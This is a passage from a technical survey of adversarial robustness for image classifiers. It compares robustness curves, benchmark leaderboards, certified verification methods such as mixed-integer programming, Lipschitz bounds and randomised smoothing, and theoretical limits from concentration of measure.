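| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | 60% | 80% | B |
| Robust accuracy at 1.0 | 30% | 10% | A |
| Median distance | 0.7 | 0.8 | B |
| 10% threshold | 1.5 | 1.0 | A |
| Area up to 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.67 | B |
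| Full area, or mean distance | 0.85 | 0.68 | A |

The two curves cross twice. A is ahead below 0.2, B is ahead from 0.3 to 0.8, and A is ahead again from 0.9 upwards. Apart from the two inputs it misclassifies without any attack, B has hardly any inputs with short distances, but it also has none with long distances. B has the higher accuracy at 0.5 and the higher median, while A has the higher mean, so someone could make either classifier look more robust by choosing which score to report.

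The mean is the most sensitive to a bad attack. If the attack returned 4.8 instead of 2.4 for A's last input, A's mean would rise from 0.85 to 1.09, while its median and its 10% threshold would stay the same. If the attack found nothing for that input, the mean would have no finite value. Still, the mean is the right score to compare with the theorems of Fawzi and colleagues, which bound the average distance.

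### Crossing curves in theory and on benchmarks

Göpfert and colleagues introduced robustness curves in 2019 to avoid relying on a single perturbation size and to find out how much the choice of norm matters. For a linear classifier it matters little, since changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. With a curved boundary, the curve's shape can change too. In one of their examples, the boundary is a parabola and every data point lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from it. Robust accuracy therefore drops from 100% to 0% at size 1 in ℓ2, but it falls in steps in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, because the points' distances from the parabola are unequal in those norms.

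A year later Risse and colleagues reviewed how 22 papers from three recent machine learning conferences reported robustness. Twelve gave results for only one perturbation size, and five covered the range of sizes thoroughly. They also proved that testing a few sizes cannot settle a ranking in general. For any two finite lists of sizes with no size in common, there are data and two perfectly accurate classifiers such that one is more robust at every size on the first list and the other is more robust at every size on the second.

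Points on a line are enough for the proof. One class lies far to the left and the other far to the right, and each classifier has its boundary close to a different class. Attacks of the sizes in question can then push only the left-hand class across one boundary and only the right-hand class across the other. We can make each curve drop wherever we like by choosing how to space the points in each class.

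The curves of real networks also cross, as those of the two CIFAR-10 networks described earlier did between 1/255 and 4/255. Risse and colleagues found that on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, the curves of networks trained for an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 change slope at about 0.1. This suggests that training can be tailored to the test, since it may have pushed the boundary only just past the size that testers would use.

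In the largest recent comparison, Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 networks and ten ImageNet networks at ten perturbation sizes. As the size varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places under ℓ2 perturbations, and all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two under ℓ∞ perturbations. These counts probably overstate the instability. When networks have similar robust accuracy, a small difference can move one of them several places, and a robust accuracy near 50% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

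But some of the reversals are too large to be noise. At the ℓ2 benchmark size of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and colleagues kept 71.1% accuracy, against 58.9% for one that Maini and colleagues trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. At larger sizes the order reverses, and the area under the Maini network's curve is slightly larger. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose order reverses beyond the benchmark size.

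### The defence optimality index

To rank networks without choosing a size, Scionis and colleagues compare each curve with the best that any network in a pool achieves. For every input x they take the largest distance in the pool,

d(x) = max r_f(x) (over all networks f in the pool),

and call the curve built from these distances the defence frontier. The defence optimality index of a network is

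index(f) = (area under the curve of f) / (area under the frontier).

The area under a curve is a mean distance, so the index is the mean distance of f divided by the mean of d(x). If the pool contains A and B, and their distances are paired in the order given, the frontier has a mean of 0.92. A then scores 0.85 / 0.92 = 92% and B scores 0.68 / 0.92 = 74%. Adding a third network with a distance of 3.0 on every input lowers the scores of A and B to 28% and 23%, although neither classifier has changed.

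Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the index is relative to the pool, and they have released a fixed pool for others to use. The pool doesn't affect the order of two networks, though, because the index divides every network's mean distance by the same number. Ranking by the index is therefore the same as ranking by mean distance, and it is just as sensitive to inputs with very long distances.

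On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, a network by Gowal and colleagues has the highest index, 87.7%, followed by networks by Cui and colleagues (83.8%) and Wang and colleagues (83.7%). But at the benchmark size of 8/255, the Cui and Wang networks each have 67.8% robust accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the Gowal network, so the Gowal network's higher index must come from its accuracy at other sizes.

No single index covers all norms. The Gowal network, trained on ℓ∞ attacks, ranks 16th of 20 in ℓ2. A network that Jiang and colleagues trained on ℓ1 attacks ranks first in ℓ1 and third in ℓ2, but 16th in ℓ∞. Even within one norm, as Scionis and colleagues note, the area does not show whether a network is stronger against small perturbations or large ones. They advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their application.

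### The case for a fixed size

If an application limits the attacker to changes of at most 8/255, for example because larger ones would be noticed, then accuracy at 8/255 is what matters. The mean distance also rises when a network lengthens distances that were already beyond the attacker's reach.

Robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size is also easier to measure, because the attack only has to find some perturbation within that size, not the shortest one. If an attack returns a distance of 0.45 for an input where 0.2 would have been enough, robust accuracy at 0.5 is still correct, but the mean and the area are too large.

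In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues present a public leaderboard built mainly to make results comparable. They count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and say it is often unclear which defences really work. Attacks adapted to each defence would be more thorough, but they take a lot of time and differ from one defence to the next. The leaderboard therefore runs AutoAttack on every network, at one perturbation size per dataset and norm. To be accepted, a network must in general have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying, because defences that break these rules often only obstruct the attack. Croce and colleagues also invite others to submit stronger attacks, and they rank each network by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

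Comparing full curves need not take many more queries when two networks are far apart. Scionis and colleagues point out that extra queries can only lower a curve. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established network's curve after 12,000, one can reject the new network without running the remaining 8,000. This shows that the established network does better at 12,000 queries, but not that its true distances are longer, since its true curve may also lie below its measured one.

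### The current leaders at the benchmark sizes

The best entries on RobustBench have changed little lately. In April 2026, the newest networks on its CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list were from 2024, and the leader on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes, was from 2023.

| Dataset and norm | Size | Leader's robust accuracy | Leader's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
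| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

The CIFAR-10 leader in ℓ∞ is a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues, who added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the same list, and a network trained only on clean images scores 0%. The runner-up, which adds one operation to the leader's network, shows why the ranking uses the lowest known accuracy. Its 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack would put it first, but a stronger attack, which replaces the added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients, lowers its accuracy to 73.10%.

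Each leaderboard entry is one point on a curve, but it limits the values the other summaries can take. Against known attacks, 73.7% of the CIFAR-10 images have distances above 8/255 for the leader, so its median and 10% threshold are both above 8/255, and its mean distance is at least 0.737 × 8/255, or about 5.9/255. The CIFAR-100 leader has a median below 8/255. For the network with clean training, the 10% threshold is also below 8/255, but the leaderboard doesn't show how far below. These figures are therefore only a very loose test of a theory that predicts thresholds.

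Robust accuracy also leaves out clean accuracy, which is where the curve starts. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of networks on RobustBench with that of ordinary classifiers. The 98 networks on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list averaged 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy. Their average clean accuracy was 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier's and 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. For the 41 networks that Bunzel could match to an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture, the gap was 7.9 points.

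### Comparing datasets and resolutions

In the table above, the ℓ2 test on CIFAR-10 is much milder than the ℓ∞ test, because an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows ℓ2 lengths of up to 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The accuracies therefore don't show that CIFAR-10 networks are more robust in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞. Comparing results between datasets is even harder, because the unit of length can change.

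Two measured thresholds are comparable only after conversion to the same pixel scale. A distance of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 127.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. Many programs also divide pixel values by their standard deviation before passing them to the network. If that standard deviation is 0.25, every distance becomes four times as large.

Resolution has a similar effect. Suppose someone enlarges every image by copying each pixel into a 2-by-2 block, and the classifier averages each block back into one pixel before classifying the image as it did before. Its decisions stay the same, but the attacker now has to alter four copies of each pixel, so the minimal perturbation is twice as long in ℓ2, four times as long in ℓ1 and unchanged in ℓ∞. The ℓ2 factor is the square root of the fourfold increase in D.

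Dividing an ℓ2 length by √D removes this effect and gives the root-mean-square change per number. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 becomes about 2.3/255. Scionis and colleagues use an ℓ2 size of 3.0 for ImageNet, which is six times as large but becomes only about 2.0/255 for 224-by-224 colour images. The division is right for enlarged copies of the same picture, but whether it is right for two different datasets depends on how far apart their classes are.

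Risse and colleagues propose using the distance between the two closest inputs with different labels as a yardstick. They searched several datasets for this pair after scaling all values to between 0 and 1 and removing duplicates and corrupted data.

| Dataset | Numbers per input | Smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes | Smallest ℓ2 distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.88 | 3.03 |
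| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.36 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.27 | 3.61 |
| German traffic signs | 3,072 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12,288 | 0.27 | 5.24 |

CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs have the same number of dimensions, but their smallest distances between classes differ by a factor of four in both norms, so the number of dimensions alone can't determine the scale for judging attack sizes. The MNIST test is harder than the CIFAR-10 test relative to the distance between classes, because the usual ℓ∞ attack size of 0.3 for MNIST is 34% of that distance, while 8/255 for CIFAR-10 is about 12%.

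Any classifier has to trade accuracy against robustness once the perturbation size reaches half the distance between classes. Risse and colleagues give the full distance, but the midpoint between two images of different classes is already within reach of both, and whatever class the classifier assigns to it is wrong for at least one of them. The trade-off starts at an ℓ∞ size of about 0.135 (34/255) for CIFAR-10, well above the benchmark size, and at about 0.035 for the traffic signs, just above 8/255.

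This limit concerns only the closest pair. It rules out perfect robustness at such sizes but does not apply to the other images, so it hardly constrains a 10% threshold. It also depends on the sample, because a larger sample is likely to contain a closer pair. Judging thresholds would require the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, over nearly the whole dataset.

### Perturbations that change the true label

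A large enough perturbation can turn one real image into another of a different class. A classifier that then changes its answer is right, but the usual definition of robust accuracy counts the change as an error. Some of the errors counted at the far end of a robustness curve may therefore be correct decisions, and the 10% threshold and the full area both depend on that end. Cutting the area off at some maximum size avoids the problem but requires choosing a size again.

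Another remedy is to confine the attacker to the input's Voronoi cell as well, which is the region closer to that input than to any other data point. For example, suppose two data points with different labels lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and the permitted size is 0.7. Under the usual rule, the attacker can move the first point to 0.7, where it is closer to the second. The ranges the two points can reach overlap, so no classifier can be right everywhere in both. Under the Voronoi rule, the attacker must stop short of 0.5. A classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest data point then makes no errors on the training data even under attack, whatever the permitted size.

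That result is also a reason for doubt, because nearest-neighbour classifiers of this kind get a perfect score on their training data but do poorly on new photographs when they compare images pixel by pixel. The cells also shrink as the dataset grows, and they depend on pixel distance, which may not match where a person would say one class ends. The rule should make little difference for the small perturbations used on CIFAR-10, since 8/255 is far below half the smallest distance between classes.

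### Text, where there is no natural norm

A text classifier reads a sequence of words or word fragments, which can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.03. Researchers can instead count edits, such as the number of words replaced or added, and plot accuracy against that number. This resembles the ℓ0 norm, but even one edit can change the correct label, since inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Alternatively, researchers can measure the attacker's computation. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe and colleagues study how attack and defence trade off when both use more computation. They argue that tests with a fixed amount of computation and a handful of model sizes support only limited conclusions, since scaling up the computation or the models could drastically change the attack's success rate. Measuring computation also gives a threshold, the amount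 needed to reduce accuracy to 10%. But a more efficient attack would lower that threshold without any change in the classifier, and no theorem about distances in input space applies to it.

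## Certified bounds on the smallest perturbation

An attack gives only an upper bound on r(x), and a lower bound requires a certificate. The certified radius is the perturbation length that the certificate covers. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose certified radius is at least ε. It counts only correct answers because a certificate proves that an answer is stable, and a wrong answer can be stable too, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

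True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so the true threshold T(q) lies between the perturbation sizes at which those two accuracies fall to q. If a formula predicts that accuracy falls to 10% by size 1, an attack can confirm the prediction, but refuting it requires certifying more than 10% of the inputs at size 1.

### Exact verification

Most exact methods apply to networks of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs y = max(z, 0), so it is either off (y = 0) or on (y = z). Once we fix which neurons are on, the whole network is a linear formula, and finding the nearest input that it misclassifies is a routine calculation. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns.

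Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, leave the search through these patterns to a mixed-integer solver, a program for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each neuron they work out a lower limit l and an upper limit u on z, and add a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

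If a = 0, these constraints force y = 0, and if a = 1, they force y = z. The solver then minimises the length of the perturbation, subject to some wrong class scoring at least as high as the right one. Linear constraints are enough to express the length in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, while ℓ2 makes the objective quadratic.

For example, a network might have one input x and two neurons, y₁ = max(x, 0) and y₂ = max(−x, 0). Its score is 2 − y₁ − y₂, and it classifies the input correctly when the score is positive. The original input is x = 0. If only the first neuron is on, the score is 2 − x, which reaches 0 at x = 2. If only the second is on, the score is 2 + x, which reaches 0 at x = −2. Both neurons can be on, or both off, only at x = 0, where the score is 2. The minimal perturbation therefore has length 2.

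Solvers can handle larger networks because most neurons never switch within the permitted region. If u ≤ 0 the neuron is always off, and if l ≥ 0 it is always on, so neither case needs a variable a. In one MNIST network with 4,804 neurons, Tjeng and colleagues found that an average of 121 could switch under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. The same architecture trained on PGD examples had 546 neurons that could switch and took 136 seconds. Their largest network, for CIFAR-10, had 107,496 neurons, and the solver hit its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images.

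An alternative is an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. One such solver, Reluplex, splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when it has to. Each run checks only one perturbation size, so finding r(x) requires bisection. Exact verification is NP-complete, and every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Reluplex could need a few hours for a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. Researchers are still looking for faster encodings. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a language model to search for formulations that mixed-integer solvers handle more efficiently, and the problems it covers include finding minimal ℓ1 perturbations.

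*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex to measure how much the Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbations exceed the smallest possible ones. For ten MNIST images and a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, it searched for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would make the network classify each image as each of the nine other digits. The solver finished 38 of the 90 cases on a normally trained network and 81 on an adversarially trained copy. On both networks, the smallest perturbations were on average about 12% smaller than the attack's. In many cases they were 30% or 40% smaller, because gradient descent had settled on a worse solution, and random starting steps did little to help.

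The 12% may not hold for the cases that the solver failed to finish. On the normally trained network, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 for the finished cases and 0.063 for all 90, so the solver mostly finished the ones with short distances. In the 35 cases that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the mean minimal distance from 0.039 to 0.165, so it had moved the decision boundary further away and not merely obstructed the attack. No attack could have established this. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the distance became shorter.

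### Faster relaxations

A relaxation lets a take any value between 0 and 1. The last two constraints then combine into

y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

If z can range from −1 to 1, a relaxed neuron with z = 0 may output anything from 0 to 0.5, while the real neuron outputs 0. The relaxed network's possible outputs include every output of the real network, so if no perturbation up to ε changes the relaxed network's answer, none changes the real network's. However, a perturbation that changes the relaxed network's answer may leave the real network's answer unchanged. The relaxed problem has no whole-number variables, so it is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly.

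Interval arithmetic needs even less computation, because it tracks only the range of each neuron. In the two-neuron example, x lies between −ε and ε, so each neuron outputs between 0 and ε. The score is then at least 2 − 2ε, which gives a certified radius of 1, half the true distance. The bound is loose because it allows both neurons to output ε at once, which is impossible. The linear relaxation keeps each neuron's dependence on x. It gives y₁ ≤ (x + ε)/2 and y₂ ≤ (ε − x)/2, so the two outputs add up to at most ε, and the certified radius is the true distance of 2.

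On real networks, even the better relaxations can give bounds far below the true minimal distance. Tjeng and colleagues compared several relaxations with the exact minimal distance on small MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons. In ℓ∞, the best relaxed bound was less than half the exact value. These networks were trained in the ordinary way, and relaxations tend to give weak bounds on networks not trained to suit them.

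Some verifiers, such as β-CROWN, combine the two approaches. β-CROWN tightens its bounds by splitting the problem according to whether a neuron is on or off. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the more scalable methods.

### Lipschitz bounds

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance t changes its output by at most L · t. Suppose that a network's list of logits is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2. A perturbation δ then moves that list by at most L‖δ‖₂. The margin between the right class and a rival shrinks fastest when one logit falls and the other rises by the same amount, and it then shrinks by √2 times the distance moved. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

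‖δ‖₂ < m(x) / (√2 · L),

where m(x) is the margin. With a margin of 3 and L = 1, the certified radius is 2.12. Once L is known, computing the radius takes a single forward pass.

The usual way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector, and for ReLU it is 1. In the two-neuron example, each linear layer stretches by √2, so the product is 2. Dividing the score of 2 by this gives a certified radius of 1, again half the true distance. There is no further factor of √2 because the network has a single score. In deep networks, the overestimates from each layer multiply. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports tightening such a bound on CIFAR-10 from 35.45 to 13.58, which would make the certified radius 2.6 times as large for the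 same margin.

Many researchers instead design the network so that L is 1 from the start. They often use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so that the product of the layers' constants stays close to the network's true constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues explain why the certificate can still be smaller than the true distance to the boundary. For a two-class network with a single 1-Lipschitz score, the two are equal if the score changes at a rate of 1 along the shortest path to the boundary, but the certificate is too small if the score changes more slowly anywhere on that path. The method also excludes ordinary transformers, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

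### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier f, because it only needs f's predicted classes. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in the input, runs f on many noisy copies and returns the most common class. Suppose f assigns class A to a share p of the noisy copies of x. Certifying the smoothed classifier requires knowing how far p can fall when an attacker shifts x by δ.

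The proof uses the worst f consistent with p. Shifting x by δ makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely, and the ratio of new to old likelihood depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of δ. The ratio is lowest for the copies furthest in the opposite direction. The worst f therefore returns A for every copy up to some cutoff c in the direction of δ and another class beyond it.

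Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Before the shift, the share of A is Φ(c/σ) = p, so c = σΦ⁻¹(p). The shift brings x closer to the cutoff by ‖δ‖₂, and the share becomes Φ((c − ‖δ‖₂)/σ). This is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < c, so the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is 1.16. With p = 0.75, R is only 0.34. More noise gives a larger radius only if f still classifies the noisier images correctly. The guarantee is in ℓ2. Dividing the radius by √D converts it to ℓ∞, so on CIFAR-10 a radius of 1.16 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to about 5.4/255.

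Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so one draws n noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence limit on p instead. If f assigns all n copies to class A, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). A limit of 0.99 therefore requires 688 copies, all assigned to A. With 100,000 such copies, the limit is 0.99993 and R is 1.91, the largest radius this procedure can certify with σ = 0.5, however robust the smoothed classifier is. The certified curve therefore drops to zero at 1.91, which can make the lower bound on a 10% threshold much too small. At this confidence level, up to about one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong.

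Brau, Rossolini and colleagues stress that the guarantee is for the smoothed classifier, not for the original network f. On the same image, f may have a minimal perturbation of 0.01. It would therefore be a mistake to compare a smoothing radius with the perturbation size found by an attack on f, since the two numbers are distances to different decision boundaries.

### Estimates on both sides of the distance

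For larger networks, researchers have tried to bracket the true distance between an upper bound found by an attack and an estimated lower bound. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) did this for 500 CIFAR-10 images in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*. For the upper bound, they ran PGD in very small steps until the first misclassification, ran a second attack chosen for each norm, and kept the shorter perturbation. For the lower bound, they used CLEVER, which measures gradients at random points around the input, extrapolates to the largest gradient in that region and divides the margin by it. This resembles a Lipschitz certificate, but the lower bound isn't guaranteed because the random points can miss the largest gradients.

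| Training | Norm | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | CLEVER above attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ℓ2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Random noise and augmentation | ℓ2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Adversarial | ℓ2 | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |
| Random noise and augmentation | ℓ∞ | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |

The CLEVER score is wrong whenever it exceeds the attack's distance. The last column gives only a lower bound on the error rate, because CLEVER can also exceed the true distance while staying below the attack's. Siedel and colleagues suggest that training on random noise made the network look smooth at the random points where CLEVER samples. More sampling lowers the error rate, but on the standard network it took 18.5 hours to reduce the ℓ2 rate from 37% to 15%.

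Brau, Rossolini and colleagues derive a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation from an attack. They move from x in a straight line along the gradient's direction until the class changes, at a distance t. They prove that, for a smooth classifier and an input close enough to the boundary, the smallest perturbation is larger than t/ρ, where ρ can be any number between √2 and 2. With their preferred value of 1.46, a class change at t = 0.10 would mean that the smallest perturbation is between 0.068 and 0.10.

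It is hard to know what counts as "close enough", because that depends on the network's first and second derivatives over a whole region. The limit was estimated from test images, using the shortest perturbation from three attacks as the true distance. Below the estimated limit, the lower bound failed on one of 852 CIFAR-10 images and four of 745 traffic signs. The failure rate is low, but the bound is not a certificate. The 852 images are also the closest to the boundary among the 5,424 within a distance of 0.5, so the method has little bearing on the images that are harder to attack, which determine a 10% threshold.

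### Certified and attacked accuracy

In January 2026, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled 1-Lipschitz networks to as many as two billion weights. Their certified accuracies in ℓ2 were higher than those of earlier Lipschitz networks at almost every size they tested. The best were:

| Dataset | Clean | Size 0.14 | Size 0.28 | Size 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
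| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On ImageNet, a network trained for larger perturbations had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at perturbation size 1. Its 10% threshold on the test images must therefore be above 1 for any attack, including future ones.

The CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench keeps 85.0% accuracy under attacks of ℓ2 size 0.5, while Hu and colleagues certify 55.8% accuracy at 0.42. The 29-point difference does not measure how loose the certificate is, because the networks are different. The certified network may be less robust, since its design restricts every layer.

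Tjeng and colleagues report results that can be compared on the same network, norm and perturbation size. The table converts their error rates to accuracies. Every network was trained with a method designed to improve the relaxed certificate in the last column, and each MNIST row is a separate network trained for the perturbation size shown.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ size | Clean | Under PGD | Exact | Relaxed certificate |
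|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.1% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 95.8% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 82.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.6% | 77.3% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 73.9% | 60.8% | 51.0% | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.9% | 51.8% | 49.8–50.2% | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 27.1% | 23.5% | 22.4–22.7% | 21.5% |

A wide gap can come from a loose certificate, a weak attack or both, and here the exact figures show how much each contributes. At size 0.4 the gap is 23 points, because PGD overstates robust accuracy by about 10 points and the relaxation understates it by about 13. At 0.2 the gap is eight points, and the relaxation accounts for almost seven of them. The images PGD missed mostly had a minimal perturbation slightly smaller than the permitted size, so a robustness curve measured with PGD would drop at larger perturbation sizes than the true curve.

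Exact verification can divide up the gap only if the solver finishes. On an MNIST network with a single layer of 500 neurons, the solver ran out of time on 16% of the images, so robust accuracy at perturbation size 0.1 could be anywhere between 69.2% and 85.6%. On average, 298 of the 500 neurons could switch on or off. Tjeng and colleagues then set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but the range for robust accuracy narrowed to between 81.7% and 85.0%. The certified figure rose by more than 12 points, probably because the network had become easier to verify rather than more robust.

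Lower bounds on the smallest successful perturbation are harder to prove for networks trained only on clean inputs. Even on a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, Reluplex finished fewer than half as many ℓ∞ cases after clean training as after adversarial training. For large networks trained only on clean inputs, the only tight bound therefore tends to be the upper bound found by attacks.

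## Limits that hold for every classifier

An attack gives an upper bound on r(x) for one network. Some theorems give upper bounds that hold for every classifier and require no attack. These bounds depend on the data distribution and on either the classifier's error rate or how it divides the data among the classes.

### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional distributions, most points lie close to any set whose probability is not negligible. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. So if a classifier's error rate on such a distribution is not negligible, most inputs must be close to one that it gets wrong.

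The simplest example is the standard Gaussian distribution, where each of the D coordinates varies independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared coordinates average 1, so a typical point has length about √D, but the standard deviation along any single direction is still 1. A flat boundary that cuts off 1% of the points therefore lies 2.33 from the centre whether D is 10 or 10 million, and an attacker only has to move a point perpendicular to that boundary to cross it.

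Let E be a set with probability α, and let E_ε contain every point within ℓ2 distance ε of E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is

P(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε),

where Φ(t) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The two sides are equal when E is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. No other shape grows more slowly.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, so that α = 0.01 and Φ⁻¹(α) = −2.326. Accuracy has fallen to 10% once E_ε has probability 0.90, and Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.282. The inequality guarantees this when

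−2.326 + ε = 1.282, or ε = 3.61.

An ℓ2 perturbation of 3.61 is therefore enough to defeat any classifier with 1% error, whatever the number of dimensions D. That is 13% of a typical input's length when D = 784 (length 28) and 6.5% when D = 3,072 (length 55.4).

| Error rate | Highest possible median distance | Highest possible 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.56 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.61 |
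| 0.01% | 3.72 | 5.00 |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 6.03 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to 0.0001%, raises the limit on the threshold by only two thirds. The limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

This calculation counts an attack as successful if the classifier's answer differs from the true class of the perturbed input, whereas robust accuracy compares the answer with the original label. The two agree as long as the perturbation doesn't change the true class.

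The limit is also only an upper bound on robustness, so a classifier can be far less robust than the inequality allows. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, give the example of two classes arranged in a checkerboard with squares of side 1. In 100 dimensions, at least 90% of Gaussian points lie within 0.023 of the other class. With a single flat boundary through the centre, the corresponding distance is 1.64.

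*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) adds Gaussian noise to one image, so that the noisy copies are Gaussian even though real images are not. If a network is wrong on 1% of the copies and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 of an error. This relates a network's adversarial errors to its errors in noise, but it sets no minimum on the error rate in noise that a better network could reach.

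### Concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on artificial data for which they could calculate the limit. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the mean ℓ2 distance from that sphere's points to the nearest error is at most about

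Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √D.

The theorem does not specify a constant factor, but in simulations it is close to 1. Errors are furthest from the other points when they form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. With D = 500 and 1% error, the limit is 2.326 / 22.4 = 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart.

One network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million new points. PGD still found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The search stayed on the sphere, so these errors lie on the data manifold and can't be explained by the inputs being unlike the training data.

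Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks with three architectures and five amounts of training data. For every network that made enough errors to estimate its error rate, the mean distance was close to the limit for that rate. The very accurate network's mean distance was somewhat below the limit. That network made no errors on 10 million inner points, so its error rate is below about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. A cap of that size would be 0.22 away on average.

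A perfect classifier for these data checks whether a point's length is above 1.15, which puts its boundary between the spheres, 0.15 from each. One of the architectures, a network with squared activations, learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data. When trained on a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million samples, but well over half of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were outside the range required for a perfect boundary. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier for the spheres from a graph of the distances between data points. The spheres' geometry therefore does not rule out robustness by itself, and the limit applies only to classifiers with a nonzero error rate.

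### Data from a smooth generator

Fawzi and colleagues apply the Gaussian assumption to a latent vector z instead of to the images. They assume that z has d coordinates and follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and that a smooth generator g turns it into an image. Moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most L · t, so a short move of z that changes the class also changes the image only slightly.

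If a classifier divides the generated images equally among K classes, the share that an attacker can push into another class with a change of length η is at least

K · [Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K) + η/L) − (1 − 1/K)].

For ten classes, this share reaches 90% when Φ(1.282 + η/L) = 0.99, which gives η = (2.326 − 1.282) · L = 1.04L. For two classes, η = 1.64L. More classes mean more boundaries, so the guaranteed perturbation is shorter.

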